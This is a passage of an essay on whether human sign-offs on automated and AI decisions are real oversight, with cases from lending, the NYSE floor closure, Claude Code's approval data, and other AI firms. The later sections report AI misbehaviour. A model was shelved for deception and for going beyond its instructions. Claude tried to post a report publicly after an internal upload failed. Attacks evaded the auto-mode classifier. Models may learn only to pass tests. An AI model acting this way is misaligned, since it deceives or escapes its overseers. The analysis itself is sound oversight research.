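Chance could easily produce a gap of this size. The lender would need more than 20,000 applications in each group to be reasonably sure that the signatory had helped. It could learn more from fewer cases by choosing at random, for overrides only, whether the signatory's decision or the model's takes effect. But it would then have to make some loans that an experienced officer had advised against, which would be hard to justify if the officer feared harm to the borrower.

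*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020) reports an experiment on overrides outside finance, in which a car-parts retailer gave managers discretion over the decisions of a data-driven tool. Their overrides significantly reduced profits overall, although the effect varied with how long a product had been on the market. The arrangement would have passed an audit that checked only whether managers were free to disagree with the tool.

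A firm can test a sign-off by randomly exempting some cases from review, but its staff still have to prepare every case as though the signatory might see it. The test can therefore miss a signatory whose main effect is to discourage bad proposals. To measure that effect, the firm has to remove the signatory from all cases and wait for people to adjust.

### The closure of the New York Stock Exchange floor

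On March 23, 2020, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) closed its trading floor after two people there tested positive for COVID-19. It kept its electronic market open without the floor, which it had never done before. The closure showed what happened when people left a mostly automated process, though it wasn't strictly a test of a sign-off, because the people on the floor didn't sign off on a model's decisions.

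About 80% of trading volume was already electronic when the floor closed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange’s Trading Floor* (2020). Floor brokers, who traded for clients such as investment funds, couldn't trade at all during the closure. Designated market makers, who must keep trading orderly in the shares assigned to them, continued remotely. Some floor brokers returned on May 26, and market makers began to return on June 17.

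Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, found that the market worked worse without the floor. One of their measures was the spread, the gap between the price at which an investor can buy a share and the lower price at which they can sell it. Spreads normally widen in a panic like that of March 2020, which would have made a simple before-and-after comparison misleading, so the researchers compared NYSE shares with similar shares on Nasdaq, which has no trading floor.

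Suppose the spread on an NYSE share rose from 5 cents to 10, while the spread on a similar Nasdaq share rose from 5 cents to 9. The method attributes the first 4 cents of the NYSE rise to the panic and only the last cent to the closure. The NYSE spread is then about 11% wider than it would have been with the floor open. Money (2023) reports that the researchers found an effect of this size.

Pricing errors also rose, by 2% to 6%, according to the University at Buffalo's *Not so fast, robots* (2023). Roesch said floor traders help because they pass on information in person and because clients can give a broker some latitude in handling an order. The researchers investigated why the floor mattered by using the two partial reopenings, which brought back different parts of its work. They concluded that meeting in person helps transfer valuable information that algorithms lack.

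Hu and Murphy (2020), in *Vestigial Tails?*, studied the NYSE closing auction, which sets each share's official closing price at 4:00 pm. Many funds have to trade at that price. Ordinary investors had to submit their auction orders by 3:50, but floor brokers could enter, change or cancel special orders called D-Orders until ten seconds before the close. NYSE published a running forecast of the closing price but left D-Orders out of it until 3:55. For much of the last 15 minutes, most investors therefore saw a forecast that omitted about a third of the auction.

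When the floor closed, D-Orders disappeared. Hu and Murphy also used Nasdaq for comparison, and they found large improvements:

| Measure at about 3:55 pm | Change during the closure |
|---|---|
| Share of the final auction volume already matched | rose from 56% to 84% |
| Error in the forecast of the closing price | fell by 1.24 percentage points relative to Nasdaq |
| Unmatched orders relative to matched orders | fell by about 6 percentage points relative to Nasdaq |

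The draft's introduction gives the fall in forecast error as 1.06 points instead of 1.24. All three improvements largely or completely reversed after floor brokers returned, which makes it less likely that the pandemic caused them.

### How both studies can be right

The two studies seem to disagree about whether floor traders helped or did harm at the end of the day. An early version of the study by Brogaard and colleagues, quoted in Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?*, found that the floor helped most around the opening and closing auctions.

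Most of the disagreement comes from what they measured. Hu and Murphy found the largest improvements in the forecast of the closing price, not in the closing price itself. During the closure, the closing price moved further from the last ordinary trade, by about 0.04 percentage points relative to Nasdaq, and only about half of this reversed when the floor reopened. Hu and Murphy thought the move might have had another cause. They also checked whether prices bounced back the next morning, which would suggest that the closing prices had been wrong, and found no significant change. Their draft is therefore strong evidence that investors had better information without the floor, but weak evidence that they got better prices. The final version of *Vestigial Tails?* is firmer, presenting the closure as support for the idea that late orders through floor brokers make closing prices less efficient.

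The closure removed the floor brokers and also their exclusive right to use D-Orders, which could be submitted late. According to NYSE figures cited by Hu and Murphy, D-Orders fell from about 30% of closing auction volume to nothing, while one type of ordinary order that investors had to submit before 3:50 rose from 50% to 70%. Many investors were apparently sending similar orders earlier because they could no longer send them late. That would have improved the forecast even if the floor brokers' judgement had been excellent. Brown's *The Quote Not Taken*, which also uses the closure to study opening auctions, similarly attributes much of the mispricing in them to how exchanges design their auctions.

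Hu and Murphy suggest another way to reconcile the results. Some market-making firms also have trading operations on the floor, and they must keep spreads narrow during the day. Their special access at the close may partly compensate them for this. If so, investors in the closing auction bore some of the cost of the narrower spreads that Brogaard and colleagues observed.

NYSE has argued that its floor brokers improve closing auctions. NYSE (2020) reported in June that prices were often less distorted in auctions where floor brokers were especially active. This is weaker evidence than either study, because brokers may choose to be active in auctions that would have gone well anyway. NYSE also earned an estimated $52 million to $101 million in fees from D-Orders in 2018.

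By the definition used here, the trading floor was not ceremonial, because removing it changed spreads, pricing errors and the behaviour of the closing auction. The definition does not cover whether those changes were good, and a firm that tests a sign-off by removing it could easily get the same mixed result.

NYSE has since begun to change floor brokers' role and their trading privileges separately. Lichoulas (2025), in *NYSE Closing Auction*, reports that since August 29, 2025 floor brokers have used only software that automates the entry of D-Orders. As use of the software spread, the share of D-Orders arriving in the last ten seconds allowed rose from 4.45% to 13.4%, so trading late doesn't depend on a person's typing. PolicyRisk's *NYSE Smooths Out Auction Imbalances with Quick Rule Tweaks* (2026) reports that on July 31, 2026 NYSE changed its rules to count D-Orders in its published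 figures on unmatched orders from ten minutes before the close, and to stop brokers cancelling them in the last minute. Because the brokers are still there, comparing auctions before and after that date could show how much of the problem came from the rules rather than the people.

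## What do these cases imply for claims that people oversee AI systems?

Some laws let government agencies use an algorithm only if a person oversees it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that most research finds people unable to correct an algorithm's errors and biases reliably, or to make up for its inflexibility. Officials still assume the oversight works, so they feel safer adopting algorithms, and vendors and policymakers face less accountability when the algorithms do harm.

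A rule like this could leave people worse off than no rule at all. Suppose a vendor offers a welfare agency software that would wrongly stop 1,000 of every 10,000 payments. The agency would normally refuse to buy it, but the vendor suggests that a caseworker confirm each decision to stop a payment. The agency expects her to catch 800 of the mistakes, so it buys the software. If she catches only 150, the agency wrongly stops 850 of every 10,000 payments.

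Green's criticism fits Cigna's doctors, who had almost no time and opened no files. It applies less well to the suppliers using Credit2B and the loan officers in Tian Lu's field experiment, whose own judgement improved their decisions. A law could try to require the conditions that helped these people, such as knowing the customer or being encouraged to question the advice, but these are much harder to require than a signature.

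Green's worry about accountability has a partial answer too. A rule or promise that a human would decide gave Uber's drivers and Cigna's patients something to sue over. But this helps only if somebody sues and the court asks for evidence.

### How people approve an AI agent's actions

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, such as editing files and running commands on a programmer's computer. For a long time, users of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, had to approve each such step by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

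Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Like a low override rate, that figure proves little on its own, because most of the commands are probably safe.

Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment with planted errors. It hired 1,053 paid testers to do coding work, and partway through each session the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study was about. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, a program that checks each action and blocks risky ones. From the published totals, the results were:

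| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. If either could have blocked a command, together they would have stopped 943, only six more than the 937 that auto mode stopped alone, so requiring a tester's approval on top of auto mode would have added very little.

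The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue made them worse, but more breaks would not have solved most of the problem, because they were already missing about five in six dangerous commands when they were fresh.

The testers had less to lose than a programmer whose own files are at risk, so real users may do better. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. Users at its business customers that adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Anthropic reports that 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, against 2.4% of auto mode sessions. But the comparison covers only sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, and users were not assigned to the two modes at random.

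Many users had stopped reviewing commands one by one. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule approving certain commands in advance, and the share was rising by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. These users still had formal authority over every command, but they had used it to stop making the later decisions themselves.

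The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan sets out what the agent intends to do, and the user is usually the best judge of whether they want that. An individual command may be technical and arrives in the middle of other work. Some rejections may only be requests for small changes, and Anthropic doesn't report whether the rejections improved the results. Still, people seem to use their authority much more when they get a few decisions they can understand.

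An overnight test at Google fits this. In *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon*, Weale, Yang and Biernat (2026) let an AI model work unattended for 11 hours to make a large program faster. In the morning, the engineers accepted two of its optimisations and rejected four, so their review changed the outcome. But the test was a demonstration for a product launch and produced only a handful of proposals, which gave the engineers unusually good reasons to read each one.

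Anthropic made Claude Code's auto mode the default for many customers in August 2026. In this mode, a program can block the agent's actions. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode therefore works as a referral rule, and whoever trains the program has real authority over most of the agent's actions. When the safety company Apollo Research attacked it, the program missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

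Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves. That advice relies on people being far more careful with important commands than the testers were with clearly dangerous ones.

### What Google DeepMind's 88% leaves out

AI companies also publish figures on how much people take part in building AI. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to the news site Decrypt. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that AI is automating some parts of AI research while humans remain involved.

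Typing a one-line request and throwing out the first three attempts both count as steering a change, so the 88% figure doesn't distinguish between them. This percentage also depends on company rules. If DeepMind required engineers to start every task by clicking a button, and counted the click as steering, the figure would rise to 100% even though the code would be the same.

The other 12% is just as hard to interpret. If a company makes 10,000 changes a week, 12% is 1,200. Those could all be spelling corrections, or could include changes to the software that monitors AI agents. Somebody may also have reviewed them before they took effect, since reviewing a change is different from steering it.

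A more useful figure would be how often reviewers reject or substantially change what the AI has written, and how often they were right to do so. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that developers review that code, but gives no rejection rate. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has said humans will keep oversight as AI helps to build its successors. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 in about five weeks that autumn. Reviewers may well have kept up, but we can't tell from a promise of oversight whether they did.

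### What one refusal shows

OpenAI makes a similar claim about its own research in *Research acceleration* (2026). It says that people still set research priorities, judge results and decide whether to expand, pause or release a system. Agents do a growing share of the work below that level. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that agents complete 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help.

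On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October, according to *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026).

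The sign-off requirement had a real effect, because without it customers would presumably have got the model. OpenAI also gave up a planned launch while preparing to sell shares to the public, so the refusal probably did it some commercial harm. It had used its authority in smaller ways before. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some model work in August over safety concerns. OpenAI also delayed an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, to add safety testing, then released it in September with its strongest hacking abilities limited to trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

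But one refusal isn't enough to judge how well OpenAI rejects unsafe models. An outsider would also need to know how many models went through the same tests, how narrowly the others passed, and whether the ones that passed later caused harm. A company that rejects one model in twenty may have caught the only unsafe one, or it may have missed four others.

The tests could also become less informative after a refusal. Developers will work on the next model until it passes, which might make it more honest or might only teach it to behave well in situations that resemble the tests. ABN Amro had a similar advantage when it sought a AAA rating for its CPDO, because it knew roughly how S&P would test the product. Testers can guard against this by keeping some tests secret from the developers, as Apollo Research did with some of its attacks on auto mode.

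A decision about release also doesn't show what happens inside the company. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff use it. That sign-off is separate from the release decision, and GPT-6.1's cancelled launch doesn't show how strictly OpenAI applies it or how closely anyone reads what agents do in an afternoon of research. Jim Simons had similar authority over the models at Renaissance.

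### Asking signatories to explain what they signed

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted a more direct check on the people who put their names on papers. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier for people to write a paper that solves an important problem without understanding the problem, the field or why anyone cares. All listed authors must be human and take responsibility for the paper. The organisers worried that some authors would be unable to answer basic questions about their own results.

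Each paper submitted to STOC 2027 therefore needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains it. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the speaker must appear on screen and may use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk. STOC treats a paper without a video as withdrawn. Huiberts notes in *The STOC Video* that the conference has asked for videos since 2020, originally because of COVID, but reviewers can now use them to judge a paper and can reject it for a poor talk alone.

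Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, which is understandable. The conference's public list has 1,665 papers. At 25 minutes each, the videos would take about 690 hours to watch, or seven hours for each of the 99 programme committee members. But authors can't be sure that nobody will watch theirs, so the rule may discourage some people from submitting work they can't explain. STOC calls its new policies experiments and has yet to show whether this one works.

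An author could also memorise an explanation that an AI had written. A live conversation would be harder to fake, because the reviewer could ask what happens if one assumption changes. Only one author has to speak, so co-authors can still sign a paper they don't understand. An author can understand a proof well and still miss a mistake in it.

The idea would transfer easily to finance. An auditor could pick ten claims at random that a doctor had refused and ask what the doctor knew about each patient when signing. Cigna's doctors would probably have been able to explain the rule for vitamin D tests but not to say anything about the patients. The test would miss the Barclays managers who were afraid to override Lending Advisor, because they could have explained their loans very well.

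STOC expects its own reviewers to use AI "to support, not replace, their judgment" and to describe how they used it, but it doesn't require them to make a video or pass any similar test.

### Can people lose influence while institutions look the same?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues much more broadly that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden takeover, as AI gradually replaces human work and thought. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on them, and that dependence would weaken even if people still voted and shopped and the institutions kept their familiar form.

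British banking gives this some support. At HSBC, a score that began as advice gradually came to determine the decision. Nobody had to plan that outcome at the start, because each step made sense to the bank at the time.

Barry, the Barclays manager who refused loans he thought would hurt his customers, is an even better example. The bank had never asked him to protect customers from debt. He did so because he cared about them, and he could because the bank needed a person to make the decision. Once staff had to follow the score, customers lost that protection, though nobody had decided to remove it.

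The other financial cases support the argument less, because much of the authority that clerks and branch managers lost passed to other people. That may be unfair, but it didn't reduce human influence as a whole. A sceptic could likewise argue that if a company's owners can still change or switch off its AI agents, the owners have the influence.

People also sometimes took decisions back. Congress told federal agencies to stop relying on credit ratings, and the NAIC gave its analysts a way to challenge them. But the right to take back a decision is less useful to an organisation that can no longer make the decision itself. The NAIC faced this problem in 2026, when it temporarily lost some agencies' ratings.

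It would also be a mistake to assume that more human influence is better, as the rating agencies' upward adjustments before 2008 show.

### Where the comparison with finance breaks down

A scorecard uses a fixed formula to predict only whether a borrower will repay, and the lender finds out within a few years. An AI agent might write a program, draft a contract and email a supplier in one session. Its work has no cut-off score, so an override rate is hard even to define. A user who changes one line in a thousand may have fixed a spelling mistake or prevented a disaster, so the number of changes doesn't show how much they mattered.

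People may also find out very late, or never, whether a decision was right. Knight Capital moved one piece of code and took seven years to discover what it had broken. If an agent's report leads a company to drop a good project, nobody may ever know it was a mistake. The closest financial comparison is a property insurer's hurricane model, whose errors may also go unnoticed for years.

An AI agent may also know more than the person reviewing it. A loan officer can understand why a late payment lowers a credit score, even if they couldn't have worked out by how much, but a reviewer may be unable to follow an agent's proof at all. In Aghion and Tirole's theory, a principal who knows less than her agent can still protect herself by demanding evidence she can recognise. With an AI agent, the evidence might be a test that its program must pass, or a proof in a form that other software can check.

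Some of an agent's work is easier to oversee than a loan, because people can check the result without waiting three years to see whether a borrower defaults. Google's engineers could measure whether their program had become faster, and they had nearly 17,000 automatic tests to check whether it still worked.

Unlike a scorecard, an agent can also respond to a refusal at once. Anthropic reports that when auto mode blocks an action, Claude usually finds a safer way or asks the user. Similarly, the lending director's staff learned not to propose casino loans. But an agent could also look for a version of the same action that gets through, as the loan officers at the European bank did. In one session at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public website instead, but auto mode stopped it.

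So the theory of a boss and a subordinate may describe AI agents better than it described credit scores. GPT-6.1 Astra showed deception that OpenAI had not wanted, so people can't judge how far to trust an agent's proposals just from what its developers intended.

### What someone claiming oversight should be able to show

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, argue that the existing data, mostly tests of what AI can do, may not show whether people can keep overseeing AI research as it speeds up. They propose measuring the effects on oversight directly. The financial cases suggest some questions that any organisation claiming meaningful oversight should be able to answer with figures:

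- What share of the system's decisions does a person see before they take effect, and who wrote the rule that selects them?
- How often do reviewers change a decision, and how many of those changes turn out to be improvements?
- What share of planted errors do they catch, both at the start of a session and after 50 approvals?
- If the organisation removes the reviewer from a random sample of cases, what happens to the results?
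- How many cases does each reviewer handle in a day, and can they explain an approval picked at random without the system's help?
- What happened to the last ten people who refused something, and to the last ten who approved something that went wrong?
- Who can change the model, its instructions or the software that checks it, and who reviewed the most recent change?
- For which decisions will nobody ever learn the right answer, and what evidence do reviewers use instead?
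- If the system stopped working tomorrow, how long would it take people to make the same decisions themselves?
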